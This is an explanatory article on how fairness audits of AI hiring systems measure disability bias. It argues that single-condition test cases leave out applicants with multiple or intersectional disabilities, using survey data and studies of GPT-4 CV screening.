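# Multiple and intersectional disability in fairness audits of AI hiring systems

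## What a disability fairness audit measures and whom it can leave out

AI hiring systems rank, score or reject applicants, sometimes before any person has read the application. A fairness audit checks whether some groups of applicants do worse under such a system than others, and whether there is a good reason for the difference. A disability fairness audit does this for disabled applicants, who have an impairment or diagnosis such as blindness, autism, depression or chronic pain. Each impairment or diagnosis counts here as one condition.

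Employers use AI hiring software at several stages. Early on, a specialised product or a general-purpose chatbot may rank CVs by comparing them with the job description. Later, applicants may record video answers to set questions, which software then scores. Some employers use short computer games meant to measure memory, attention or willingness to take risks. Others use questionnaires about personality or about how the applicant would handle an awkward situation at work. The same condition can matter much more at one stage than at another. For example, an applicant can leave a hand tremor off her CV, but it can still affect her score in a game that times her clicks.

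### Paired tests and outcome audits

In a paired test, the auditor gives the system two applications that differ only in the characteristic under study and compares the results. Researchers first used the method on human recruiters. In one American experiment, they answered newspaper job advertisements with CVs under different names, and "white" names such as Emily and Greg drew 50% more callbacks than names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

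Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, applied the method to GPT-4, then the model behind ChatGPT. They began with the real CV of a disabled graduate student in computer science and made a control version by removing every item that hinted at disability. They then made six enhanced versions by adding a finalist's place for a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student association, each with a disability in its name. One version referred to disability in general, and the others to depression, autism, blindness, deafness and cerebral palsy. The team had GPT-4 rank each enhanced version against the control ten times for a student research job at a large software company and explain its rankings.

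The audit gives GPT-4 two CVs and a job description, then counts how often each CV ranks higher. The enhanced CV was stronger on its face, so a fair ranking should have favoured it. The researchers also checked that GPT-4 did not mark down extra awards unconnected with disability. They found prejudice against the CVs that mentioned disability, and the amount varied with the condition.

Audits that use pairs of invented CVs are appealing because the auditor chooses how the CVs differ, and so knows what caused any difference in the results. But they can only test what an application can include, so they cannot show, for example, how a colour-blind applicant would fare in a game built around red and green shapes.

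An outcome audit takes records of real applicants, each with a group label and a result, and compares success rates between groups. Glazko and colleagues describe a 2023 audit in which Kassir and colleagues studied an interactive hiring assessment using data on 400,000 people. They compared candidates who had used an accommodation for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with candidates who had not. An accommodation is a change to a test or job, such as extra time, that lets a disabled person take part on fair terms. They found that the developers' methods for reducing bias worked, which is encouraging for people who asked for an accommodation and got it. But applicants who needed one and never asked were counted in the group without accommodations, and people who gave up halfway through an assessment may not be in such data at all.

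An outcome audit also depends on knowing who is disabled, and in the United States that information will probably become scarcer. Federal contractors used to have to invite applicants to state their disability status on a standard form. Applicants could answer yes, answer no or decline to answer, but could not say which conditions they had or how many. Goldstein (2026), in *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability*, reports that the Labor Department office in charge of contractors retired the form in a rule that took effect in late September 2026. The office interprets the Americans with Disabilities Act, the main US law against disability discrimination, as barring employers from asking applicants about disability status. According to DirectEmployers (2026), contractors can still ask voluntarily if they stay within the Act. Many may prefer not to, given the office's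 interpretation.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The basic measure in an outcome audit is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the system selects or advances to the next stage. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of a comparison group, usually the group with the highest rate.

Suppose a CV screen passes 500 of 1,000 applicants without a disability, a selection rate of 50%, and 42 of 100 disabled applicants, a rate of 42%. The impact ratio for disabled applicants is 42% divided by 50%, or 0.84.

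The usual threshold for judging whether 0.84 is acceptable is the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), adopted with three other federal bodies. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure works against a group whether or not anybody intended it. The screen in the example is above this threshold, but the rule is only a rule of thumb. Under the same guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

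The 100 disabled applicants might include 80 with one condition, of whom 38 pass, and 20 with two or more, of whom only 4 pass. The impact ratio is then 0.95 for the first group and 0.40 for the second. An auditor who has only the overall ratio of 0.84 cannot see this difference. The 0.40 is also not very reliable, since four more passes among those 20 people would have raised it to 0.80.

The EEOC wrote the four-fifths rule for race, sex and ethnic group, not disability, so an auditor who holds disabled applicants' results to 0.80 is borrowing a convention. The EEOC also stated that its guidelines do not apply to employers' duties toward disabled people under the Rehabilitation Act, which covers federal agencies, contractors and recipients of federal money.

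The convention's legal footing has also weakened. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The opinion concerns Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It binds the executive branch but not the courts, as CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* points out. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These developments don't affect the arithmetic, which auditors also use elsewhere. New York City's audit law, for example,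 relies on impact ratios.

### Why the same test for everyone can be unfair

Equal selection rates are a natural goal when the characteristic is a name or a skin colour, but the nature of disability raises a difficulty that comes before setting that goal.

*Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019), a report that grew out of a workshop of disability scholars and AI developers, describes two standard models of disability. In the medical model, disability is an impairment, illness or disorder in the individual, a departure from a biomedical standard of the normal body. In the social model, disability is the product of environments and attitudes that exclude people. When a wheelchair user can't enter a building because of a staircase, the medical model locates the problem in the person's mobility impairment, and the social model locates it in the building's entrance.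 Whittaker and colleagues add that recent scholars doubt the two can be separated so cleanly. Strict versions of the social model tend to play down conditions like chronic pain, which would still hurt in a perfectly designed world.

Under the social model, a hiring test can be unfair because it treats all applicants alike, and an auditor who confirms only that they met the same conditions will miss the problem. Suppose two applicants reason equally well and have ninety seconds to solve the same written puzzle. One reads the screen. The other is blind and uses a screen reader, software that speaks the text aloud, and listening takes up most of her time. The test measures reasoning for the sighted applicant but mostly listening speed for the blind applicant. Giving her more time would make the two measurements more comparable.

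Whittaker and colleagues similarly criticize standard methods for removing bias, which typically sort people by a single variable and then check that the system works about equally well for each type. If disability arises from the interaction between a person and a particular setting, a label in a spreadsheet captures only part of it. A paired test of CVs can still detect prejudice against the label, which is a real harm. But to find a barrier within the assessment, someone has to take it both with and without the accommodation.

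### Multiple disability and intersectional groups

Two kinds of applicant can drop out of an audit, and discussions of fairness often run them together.

A person with multiple disability has two or more conditions, such as deafness and low vision. An auditor testing a video interview may find that captions are enough for a deaf applicant and that having the questions read aloud is enough for an applicant with low vision. Both findings can be correct, but an applicant with both conditions may still be unable to follow the interview, because each remedy relies on the sense that the other condition affects.

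An intersectional group consists of people who share a disability and another characteristic, such as sex, race, caste or age. A disabled Black woman belongs to such a group even if she has only one condition. A hiring system may disadvantage people with her combination of race, sex and disability without this showing in the averages for disabled people, Black people or women.

An audit can cover disability in combination with other identities and still leave out people with more than one disability. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) had six language models write conversations between hiring managers about 47 candidate profiles. One profile had no identity markers and three had only a disability. The rest included gender, nationality or caste, sometimes in combinations such as a blind Dalit woman (Dalits are the people at the bottom of the Indian caste order). This tests intersectional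 groups much more broadly than the six CVs of Glazko and colleagues. But the only disabilities included are blindness, cerebral palsy and autism, and no profile combines two of them, such as blindness and autism.

The idea of an intersectional group comes from law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) argued that American courts, like much feminist and antiracist thought, treated discrimination as happening along one axis at a time. Under that approach, the typical victim of sexism is a white woman and the typical victim of racism is a Black man, so Black women are protected only to the extent that their experience matches either group's.

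Her leading example is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women challenged the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job when it laid off workers by seniority. The court held that the plaintiffs could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". Because the company had hired women before 1964, all of them white, the court found no past sex discrimination that the seniority system could perpetuate. It dismissed the race claim and suggested joining it to another race case against the company, which the women resisted because their claim was not purely about race. The judge also worried about creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". That worry is reasonable, and anyone who designs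 test cases for an audit faces the same problem.

The court had looked at the total for women and missed that the count for Black women was zero. Crenshaw acknowledged in a note that other courts had held that Title VII does protect Black women. Splitting the total can leave a group too small to prove discrimination, as in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, another of her cases. The court left the plaintiff to prove her claim with figures on Black women alone. There were so few Black women that two more promotions would have brought them to their expected share of supervisors, and the court declined to find even a preliminary case of discrimination.

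Whittaker and colleagues extended the argument to disability and AI. They warned that research on bias cannot simply add disability as another stand-alone axis beside race and gender, partly because people have often justified discrimination against women, immigrants and Black Americans by describing them as disabled, so race, sex and class help determine who counts as disabled. They also doubted that adding more categories to a dataset would be enough, since conditions can come and go within a single day and recording them may require more surveillance. Their argument draws on history and disability studies and includes no measurements of any hiring system. It gives reason to doubt both narrow audits and the hope that a long enough list of combinations would capture everybody.

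### Coverage and interaction

The case set is the collection of applicant profiles an auditor uses to test a system. In a single-condition audit, each profile has at most one condition, or one general "disabled" label. Glazko and colleagues ran a single-condition audit, and so did Phutane and colleagues, although they also considered caste and gender.

Coverage is the share of real disabled applicants whose combination of conditions and other characteristics appears in the case set. In the invented pool above, 20 of the 100 disabled applicants have more than one condition, so a single-condition case set can cover at most the other 80. It will cover fewer if some of those 80 have conditions the auditor did not include, and fewer still if sex, race and age must also match. Auditors therefore need to list the characteristics they matched on when they report coverage.

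Poor coverage does not prove that a system is unfair to the people outside the case set. If the effects of two conditions add up, an auditor could calculate the combined result from the separate ones. Interaction is the part of a combined effect that the separate effects do not predict. Suppose a system passes 50% of applicants with no condition, 45% of deaf applicants and 45% of applicants with low vision. Each condition lowers the pass rate by five percentage points, so addition predicts 40% for people with both. If the true figure is 40%, there is no interaction, though these applicants still do worse than people with either condition alone. If it is 25%, the interaction lowers the rate by a further 15 points. Crenshaw's claim that the intersectional experience "is greater than the sum of racism and sexism" can be read as a claim that interaction exists, which can be tested for any particular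 hiring system.

Whether two conditions interact can depend on the scale. If each condition alone lowers a 50% rate to 45%, subtracting five points for each gives an expected rate of 40% for people with both, while multiplying by nine-tenths for each gives 40.5%. A true rate of 40% would therefore count as no interaction when measured in points and as a very small one when measured in proportions.

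## How many disabled applicants have more than one condition

To work out coverage, an auditor needs to know how many disabled applicants have more than one condition. Employers' records rarely help, since the form that US federal contractors used to give applicants allowed only a yes or a no. Household surveys are more useful, but they describe the whole disabled population, so the auditor has to adjust their figures to estimate the number among applicants.

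### What American and British surveys count

For the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau samples about 3.5 million households a year, and one person answers for everybody in the home. Six yes-or-no questions concern disability. EARN's *Statistics on Disability*, a guide for employers, sets them out. They ask whether a person:

- is deaf or has serious difficulty hearing
- is blind or has serious difficulty seeing, even with glasses
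- has serious trouble with concentration, memory or decisions that stems from a physical, mental or emotional condition
- has serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs
- has difficulty dressing or bathing
- has difficulty running errands alone because of a physical, mental or emotional condition

The Bureau counts a person as disabled if they answer yes to at least one question, and each yes is one type of difficulty. In 2023, 22.2 million Americans aged 18 to 64 and living outside institutions had a disability on this definition, and 43.3% of them had more than one type of difficulty. *Working-Age Adults with Disabilities Living in the Community* (Drake and Burns, 2024), from the health-policy organisation KFF, reports 44% for 2022, with 9% having four or more types. KFF's yearly breakdown, *Distribution of Adults Ages 19-64 with a Disability by Number of Disabilities*, shows that in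 2024, 56.8% had one type, 23.2% had two, 11.3% had three and 8.7% had four or more. The share with more than one type was therefore 43% or 44% in each year from 2022 to 2024.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) counts long-term health conditions instead, including depression, diabetes, back problems and autism. DWP's *The employment of disabled people 2025* (2025) reports that 56.2% of disabled people aged 16 to 64 had more than one condition in 2024/25. A longer list gives people more chances to report a second item, so the higher figure doesn't show that multiple disability is more common in Britain.

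Stevens, Carroll and colleagues (2016), in *Adults with One or More Functional Disabilities*, analysed answers to the six questions from 128,014 Americans aged 18 to 64, collected between 2011 and 2014. Their tables imply that about half of Black disabled adults had several types of difficulty, compared with 42% of white disabled adults. The same was true of about 46% of disabled women and 41% of disabled men. An audit that leaves out people with several conditions will therefore tend to leave out a larger share of disabled people who are Black or female, even if some of its profiles are of Black people and women.

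### From the disabled population to applicants

Many disabled people are not looking for work, and people with several difficulties are the least likely to have a job. CEPR (2024), a Washington think tank, reports that 74.1% of Americans aged 16 to 64 without a disability were in work, compared with 34.6% of disabled people. Among disabled people, the rate was 47% for those with one type of difficulty and 17.8% for those with several.

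These rates imply that about 22% of disabled workers have several difficulties. The overall employment rate of 34.6% is an average of 47% for people with one difficulty and 17.8% for people with several, weighted by the size of the two groups, so about 42.5% of disabled people must have several difficulties. Out of 1,000 disabled people, 425 have several difficulties, and 76 of them have jobs. The other 575 have one difficulty, and 270 of them have jobs. So 76 of the 346 disabled workers have several difficulties.

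Combining CEPR's employment rates with the 44% from the American Community Survey gives 23%, which is close, but mixing surveys is risky because their estimates of how many disabled people work differ widely. EARN reports 46.5% from the American Community Survey, almost twelve points above CEPR's rate.

In 2023, the American Community Survey found 10.3 million disabled people in work, who accounted for 14.2 million yes answers to its six disability questions. That is 3.9 million more answers than people. Each person with more than one difficulty accounts for at least one of those extra answers, so at most 38% of disabled workers had more than one.

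People in work are still only a stand-in for applicants. Stevens and colleagues separate employed people from job-seekers, so the calculation can be repeated for job-seekers within a single survey. The table multiplies their population count for each group by their rate for that group.

| Types of difficulty | Adults aged 18–64 | In the labour force | In work | Looking for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
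| One | 12.8 million | 59.6% | 6.58 million | 1.05 million |
| Two | 4.8 million | 33.4% | 1.26 million | 0.34 million |
| Three | 2.7 million | 20.2% | 0.39 million | 0.16 million |
| Four or more | 2.2 million | 13.8% | 0.22 million | 0.08 million |
| **Share with several** | **43%** | | **22%** | **36%** |

The 22% for workers matches the result from CEPR's more recent figures. There is no similar check for the 36% for job-seekers, which comes from a fairly small number of respondents and data more than ten years old. The mix of difficulties may have changed since then. About 38% of disabled adults in the older survey had trouble with concentration, memory or decisions, compared with 48% in the 2023 American Community Survey.

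Applicants include people without a job and people who want to change jobs, so the true share is probably between 22% and 36%. It may be nearer the top of that range if one counts applications instead of people, because people who are repeatedly rejected submit more applications. The share is probably lower for jobs that require a degree. In the older survey, about 30% of disabled adults with a college degree, whether or not they were working, had several difficulties, compared with 43% of all disabled adults.

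Auditors also have reason to look beyond current applicants. Four-fifths of the people with three types of difficulty were outside the labour force, and most of those gave health or disability as the reason. Some could not do paid work under any arrangement, but others may have stopped applying after a series of tests they could not complete, and an audit of current applicants will miss them. In Britain, DWP found that an average of 7.6% of disabled people without work moved into a job each year between 2014 and 2024, compared with 28.3% of non-disabled people without work. Those rates do not measure how much hiring tests contributed to the difference.

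### Whom the six questions miss

The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people who have, or have a record of, an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, such as walking or seeing. Congress widened the law in 2008 to include major bodily functions, such as normal cell growth, so that it more clearly covers conditions like cancer and diabetes, but the six questions have not changed since then.

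*Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities* (2026), by an economist at the Social Security Administration, measures the undercount. Only 34% of working-age adults who had ever had cancer, diabetes or epilepsy answered yes to any of the six questions, and 38% of those who had ever had a major depressive episode did, compared with about 70% of people who had difficulty working or using their hands. Adding these four conditions to the survey definition would raise the disabled share of working-age adults from 11% to roughly 27%, or by about 33 million people.

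Much of that gap comes from the words "ever had". Among people with a depressive episode in the past year, 49% answered yes. *Comparative performance of disability measures* (Landes, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller undercount among people whose condition currently affected their daily lives or required equipment. In that group, the six questions identified 80.3% of people with depression, anxiety or another emotional disability and 94.4% of people with a hearing disability. In a survey of 1,916 people reported in *Counting everyone*, the six questions also missed a larger share of respondents with a mental illness (17.8%) than of those with a sensory disability (0.7%).

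For hiring, the questions most need to work well among people who have jobs or want them. In July 2024, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asked people aged 16 to 75 whether a health condition or difficulty limited the paid work they could do. According to BLS's *People with Health Conditions or Difficulties that Limit Work* (2025), 30.7 million said yes, and about half of them also counted as disabled under the six questions. Only 16.1% of that half were employed, compared with 33.0% of the rest, so only about a third of the workers with a work-limiting condition counted as disabled. Among all the people with a work-limiting condition who did not count as disabled, 82% expected it to last more than three months, so few were simply recovering from a short illness.

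This evidence shows that the surveys undercount disabled people, but not whether they understate the share with more than one condition. Counting someone whose only condition is diabetes would lower that share. If all 33 million additional people had only one condition, and nobody already counted had a further one, the share would fall from 43% to about 18%. It would rise if the missing conditions belonged mostly to people the surveys already count, such as a deaf worker with depression who answers yes only to the question about hearing. The Social Security study could not determine whether the share would rise or fall, because no single survey records how far the study's four conditions overlap.

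### Difficulties and diagnoses

A stronger reason to think the 22% is too low is that several conditions can cause the same difficulty. An applicant with depression, anxiety and ADHD may answer yes only to the question about concentrating, remembering and making decisions. The Census Bureau would then record one type of difficulty for her three conditions.

*Disability Diagnoses Identified by the American Community Survey 6-Question Sequence* (Ne'eman, 2026) used a federal survey in which people who reported a difficulty also named up to three conditions that caused it. Among adults aged 22 to 64 who had trouble with concentration, memory or decisions, 24.2% named depression, 23.7% anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and 16.7% ADHD. Among people of all ages who reported such trouble, only 7.3% were autistic and 2.8% had an intellectual disability, although researchers have sometimes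 used the question about it to study these two groups.

His results also give a minimum for the share of disabled people with more than one condition. The shares for all 36 diagnostic categories add up to about 156 diagnoses for every 100 disabled people, although about 11 of the 100 named none. The other 89 therefore had 67 diagnoses beyond their first. Nobody could name more than three, so each person can account for at most two of those 67, and at least a third of disabled people must have named two or more. The real share may be well above that, because people could not report conditions beyond the third and two conditions in the same category count once. However, the sample includes children and retired people, so the figure may not hold for job applicants.

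Counting difficulties can also overstate how many people have more than one condition, because a single spinal injury may lead someone to answer yes to the questions about stairs, dressing and errands. Stevens and colleagues found that trouble with dressing or errands rarely occurred alone, as one would expect if it usually follows from another difficulty. Without those two questions, their tables imply that between 26% and 31% of disabled adults had at least two of the remaining difficulties (hearing, vision, cognition and mobility), compared with 43% for all six. So 22% is a reasonable low estimate for people in work, but the true figure could be lower.

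British data count conditions directly, which avoids this problem. DWP reports that 65.4% of disabled people with one condition were in work in 2024/25, 10.2 points above the rate for all disabled people. Since 43.8% of disabled people had one condition, they made up about 52% of disabled workers, and the other 48% had more than one. The 48% figure is a high estimate for an audit because it includes any long-term condition a person reports, even one that would make no difference to a hiring test.

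Nearly 40% of the people who gave autism as their main condition also reported a mental health condition, a category that includes depression and anxiety, and 16.7% also reported severe or specific learning difficulties. These figures include only conditions that people knew about and chose to mention, so they may miss undiagnosed anxiety, for example. An auditor who tests only a profile with autism and no other condition therefore leaves out roughly two in five autistic people, and possibly more.

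ADHD belongs to the same cluster. Ne'eman found that among Americans aged 5 to 21 who had trouble with concentration, memory or decisions, 46.6% named ADHD, 25.4% anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, 19.3% autism and 13.4% depression. These shares total more than 100%, so some must have had at least two of the four. His tables do not give a rate for any particular pair.

DWP estimates that between 1.6 and 2.0 million disabled people in Britain have both a mental health condition and a problem with their back, neck, limbs, hands or feet. That is 16% to 20% of working-age disabled people. An applicant with depression and a bad back is much more typical than one who is both blind and autistic, though perhaps a less obvious choice for a test.

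### What five single conditions cover

Suppose an auditor builds a case set from five profiles, each with one condition: blindness, deafness, autism, depression or cerebral palsy. These are the five named conditions in the CV experiment by Glazko and colleagues. The proportion of disabled applicants the set covers is the share who have only one condition, multiplied by the share of that group whose condition is one of the five.

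The low estimate above is that 22% of disabled applicants have more than one condition, which leaves 78% with one. The high estimate is 48%, which leaves 52% with one.

The second number is a rougher estimate. In Ne'eman's data, 10.8% of disabled people named depression, 6.7% deafness or hearing difficulty, 5.1% blindness or vision problems and 3.9% autism, a total of 26.5%. Cerebral palsy has no separate category, so the calculation adds an assumed three percentage points for it and rounds the total to 30%. It also assumes that the five conditions are as common among applicants with a single condition as among disabled people in general. Both assumptions are approximate. Depression, for example, is more common in the working-age part of the sample, at 15.3%.

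| Estimate | Applicants with several conditions | Most that any single-condition case set can cover | Coverage of the five profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (US disabled workers) | 22% | 78% | 23% |
| Middle (US disabled job-seekers) | 36% | 64% | 19% |
| High (UK disabled workers) | 48% | 52% | 16% |

Under the low estimate, the five profiles represent fewer than one in four disabled applicants, mostly because of the choice of conditions. Leaving out people with several conditions lowers the maximum share from 100% to 78%, and choosing only these five conditions lowers it to 23%.

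An auditor could get much higher coverage by picking more common conditions. The five most frequent diagnostic categories among disabled adults aged 22 to 64 are anxiety, depression, back problems, other musculoskeletal problems and other neurological disorders. Their shares add up to about 67%, so coverage would be at most 52% under the low estimate and 35% under the high one. The real figures would be lower, because adding the shares counts people with both anxiety and depression twice.

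Broader categories also raise coverage, at least nominally. Profiles for five of the six survey difficulties (all but dressing and bathing) would match 99% of the people with only one difficulty. But a single profile would have to represent autism, depression and brain injury, which a hiring system may treat very differently. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the auditor states how finely the case set divides conditions. However the auditor divides them, adding single-condition profiles cannot raise coverage above the limits in the third column.

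Coverage falls quickly if the profiles must also match applicants on other characteristics. Suppose all five profiles were white women under 45. Among disabled adults with one type of difficulty in the data from Stevens and colleagues, about 49% were women, 69% were white and 38% were under 45. If those characteristics are unrelated, about 13% of the group fits all three, and coverage falls to 3% under the low estimate and 2% under the high one. An auditor needs to meet this strict standard only if the system treats combinations of characteristics differently from what the separate effects of each would predict.

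The relevant count also depends on the stage of hiring. If an applicant has three conditions but mentions only one on her CV, the screening software has data on only that one. For a CV screen, the relevant count is therefore the number of conditions applicants disclose, which is probably lower than any of the survey figures.

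## How single-condition tests are built and what they found

To build a single-condition test, a researcher picks a condition, decides how the application will reveal it, keeps everything else the same and repeats the comparison many times. Tests of AI systems have mostly kept the design of earlier experiments on human employers.

### Letters to employers

Ameri, Schur and colleagues (2018), in *The Disability Employment Puzzle*, applied for 6,016 accounting jobs in the names of invented candidates. A third of the cover letters disclosed a spinal cord injury, a third disclosed Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism, and a third did not mention disability. The team chose these conditions because neither was likely to make someone worse at accounting, so discrimination would be a plausible explanation if employers responded less often to the disabled candidates.

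Few applicants mention a disability in a cover letter, so the researchers needed a natural way to bring it up. In the working paper that preceded the article, Ameri, Schur and colleagues (2015) explain that all the letters, including those from candidates without a disability, described volunteer work for a disability organisation. The disabled candidates added that they had the condition themselves and that it would not interfere with the job. An employer who disliked the volunteering would therefore have had the same reason to ignore every candidate.

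The researchers sent each employer only one application, rotated the conditions at random among twelve male names, and compared the average response to each group. Other experimenters send two applications to the same employer. In a Belgian experiment that Ameri and colleagues describe, each of 768 vacancies received one application that mentioned no disability and one from a candidate who was blind, deaf or autistic. The response rate for the disabled candidates was 47% lower.

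In the American experiment, employers showed interest in 6.58% of the candidates without a disability and 4.87% of the disabled candidates, a drop of 26%. Interest was 1.78 percentage points lower for candidates with a spinal cord injury and 1.64 points lower for those with Asperger's syndrome. Interview requests alone were 11% lower for disabled candidates, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

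The rest of the CV mattered more than which condition the candidate had. Disability lowered employers' interest by 0.86 points for candidates just out of college, but by 2.57 points for certified accountants with six years of experience. In an older French experiment, the gap was instead smaller for better-qualified candidates. Candidates without a disability were 1.78 times as likely to get a positive response as those with paraplegia when both were highly qualified, and 3.2 times as likely when both were moderately qualified. A test that varies only the condition therefore measures its effect for one kind of CV, and the effect may be quite different for another.

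*The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 306 experiments, with over 900,000 invented applications, on ten grounds of discrimination such as race, age and disability. Disabled candidates received 44% fewer positive responses on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 10% to 65%. The 2023 journal version puts the figure at 41%, according to *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* (Lippens, Neyt and Baert, 2025). The reduction was 46% for physical disabilities, such as blindness or using a wheelchair, and 38% for mental ones, such as autism or past depression. That gap is small relative to the uncertainty in the overall figure, and in 2021 Lippens and colleagues did not list disability among the grounds on which subgroups differed significantly.

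These experiments could overstate discrimination because, as Lippens, Neyt and Baert point out, a job may have unadvertised requirements for which a candidate's condition matters. They could also understate it because, as Ameri and colleagues note, some employers never read the cover letter and so could not have reacted to what it disclosed.

Like single-condition tests, two analyses that combined experiments give no estimate for people with two conditions. Lippens and colleagues classified each experiment under a single ground of discrimination. *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026) combined hiring and housing experiments up to 2024 and also analysed each ground separately, so neither analysis gives an estimate for disabled people who are also older or Black.

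There are also fewer experiments on disability to combine. Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe (2025), in *Disability discrimination in hiring*, reviewed 69 experimental studies spanning more than fifty years, whereas Lippens and colleagues counted 143 experiments on race and national origin between 2005 and 2020. Some recent disability experiments are large but narrow. Cardiff University's *UK study exposes widespread hiring bias against disabled job applicants* (2024) describes applications from wheelchair users and non-users to over 4,000 British vacancies.

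### One CV and six disability labels

Glazko and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4 in a CV experiment. That model is now several generations old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment clearly shows how each step of the design affects the result.

The team picked five conditions that differ in how common they are, whether other people can see them, and which accommodations they require. They added four disability-related items to a seven-page CV with 49 other items. They asked GPT-4 to explain the job description in plain language, rank the two CVs, and then list each candidate's pros and cons.

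The researchers also built a customised version of GPT-4, instructed to avoid prejudice against disabled people and to follow principles of disability justice. The table shows how often each version preferred the enhanced CV to the control.

| Disability named in the CV | First places with GPT-4 | First places with the customised version |
|---|---|---|
| General "disability" | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
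| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| **Total** | **15 of 60** | **37 of 60** |

The text of the paper gives these totals as out of 70, but its table lists 60 comparisons for each version.

A fair system would have scored ten out of ten in every row. GPT-4 was unreliable even when the two CVs were identical, declaring a tie in only 7 of 10 trials. In the other three it ranked one CV above the other, and in one of them its response also stated that the CVs were identical.

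The tests with awards unrelated to disability are a more useful comparison. The enhanced CV came first in all ten trials when the awards had no theme, in seven when they concerned Seattle, and in six when they concerned athletics, only one more than the five for blindness. The evidence of prejudice is therefore strong for autism and deafness, weaker for depression and cerebral palsy, and thin for blindness and the general label. The researchers' significance tests against the identical CVs divided the conditions in the same way. However, they ran the published award tests months later on an updated GPT-4, so the comparison is not exact.

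Ten trials also give only imprecise estimates. Zero first places out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%, and five out of ten with anything from 19% to 81%. A gap as wide as the one between blindness and autism would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, but it is one of the two widest among the 15 possible pairs of labels. The order of depression, cerebral palsy and deafness could easily change in another run. Because every trial used the same student's CV and the same job, more trials would only have shown more precisely how GPT-4 treated that one student.

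A disability leadership award reveals a disability, but it may also suggest that the applicant is an activist. Lippens and colleagues concluded that the hiring penalty for gay and lesbian candidates came mainly from signs of activism. GPT-4 often treated the disability items as diversity work and described the candidate's research as narrow because of them. Ameri and colleagues guarded against the activism signal by giving every candidate the same volunteer work, but the control CV in the GPT-4 experiment had none of the four items. A bias against advocacy could therefore explain part of the GPT-4 result.

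A reaction to activism probably does not explain everything. In one trial, GPT-4's output described the autism CV as showing less emphasis on leadership than the control, although the only relevant difference was that the autism CV listed an extra leadership award. That looks more like a stereotype about autistic people.

Glazko and colleagues stated that their study did not account for people with multiple marginalised identities or represent job-seekers with more than one disability. Without "a richer set of cases", they wrote, they could not be sure that the customised version's gains would reach all candidates fairly.

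### A disclosure box

Applicants can also disclose a disability by ticking a box on a form. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, asked five fairly small language models to choose one of three candidates for a job. The candidates had the same name, sex, race and stated level of qualification, but one reported a current or past disability, one reported none, and one declined to answer. The researchers used 16 occupations and three wordings of the task, randomized the order of the candidates, and collected about 102,000 samples.

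All five models favoured the candidate who said no. Llama and Mistral more often chose the candidate who declined to answer than the one who said yes, while GPT-4o-mini did the reverse. When asked to explain one of its choices, Mistral wrote that the answer "no" suggested a career built without accommodations.

With so many samples, the bias is unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is harder to interpret, because the test gave the models no CVs and made them pick exactly one of three otherwise identical people. Even a slight preference can then decide almost every choice. A real screening system has much more information and can often pass several candidates, so the same preference might change fewer results.

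The box also merges all conditions. The definition the researchers included in the task ranges from coeliac disease and migraine to deafness and paralysis, so the test cannot show how the models treat any particular condition, or two together.

In separate experiments, Kamruzzaman and Kim varied sex or race among candidates who had all ticked "yes" to having a disability, and compared the models' choices with those for profiles that didn't mention disability. Most models preferred women in both cases. When disability was included, Gemma went from favouring Hispanic candidates to favouring white ones, and Llama from Asian to Black candidates. This suggests that disability and race may interact in some models. But every candidate in the disability version was disabled, so these comparisons don't measure how disadvantaged a disabled Black candidate is against a non-disabled candidate of any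 race.

### Questions outside hiring

The same design appears in general tests of how language models answer questions about disability. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) pairs each of 234 neutral questions, on subjects such as education, finance and healthcare, with nine versions, each naming one category of disability. For example, a question about how parents can support their children's education at home became one about children with vision impairments.

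They put the questions to 21 models and scored the answers for emotional tone, how favourably they portrayed people, and quality. For each category, they counted how often the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% lower than the answer to the neutral one. Quality fell by at least that much in 47.6% of pairs for speech impairments, the highest share, and in 36.2% for sensory and cognitive disorders, the lowest.

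Which group fares worst depends on the score. Vision impairments had the second-lowest share of drops in quality, at 37.0%, but the third-highest share of drops in how people were portrayed, at 60.7%. Panda and colleagues counted only the drops. Even if mentioning a disability had no systematic effect, many pairs would differ by more than 5%, and some of those differences would be drops. Comparing categories is therefore more informative than reading each percentage on its own.

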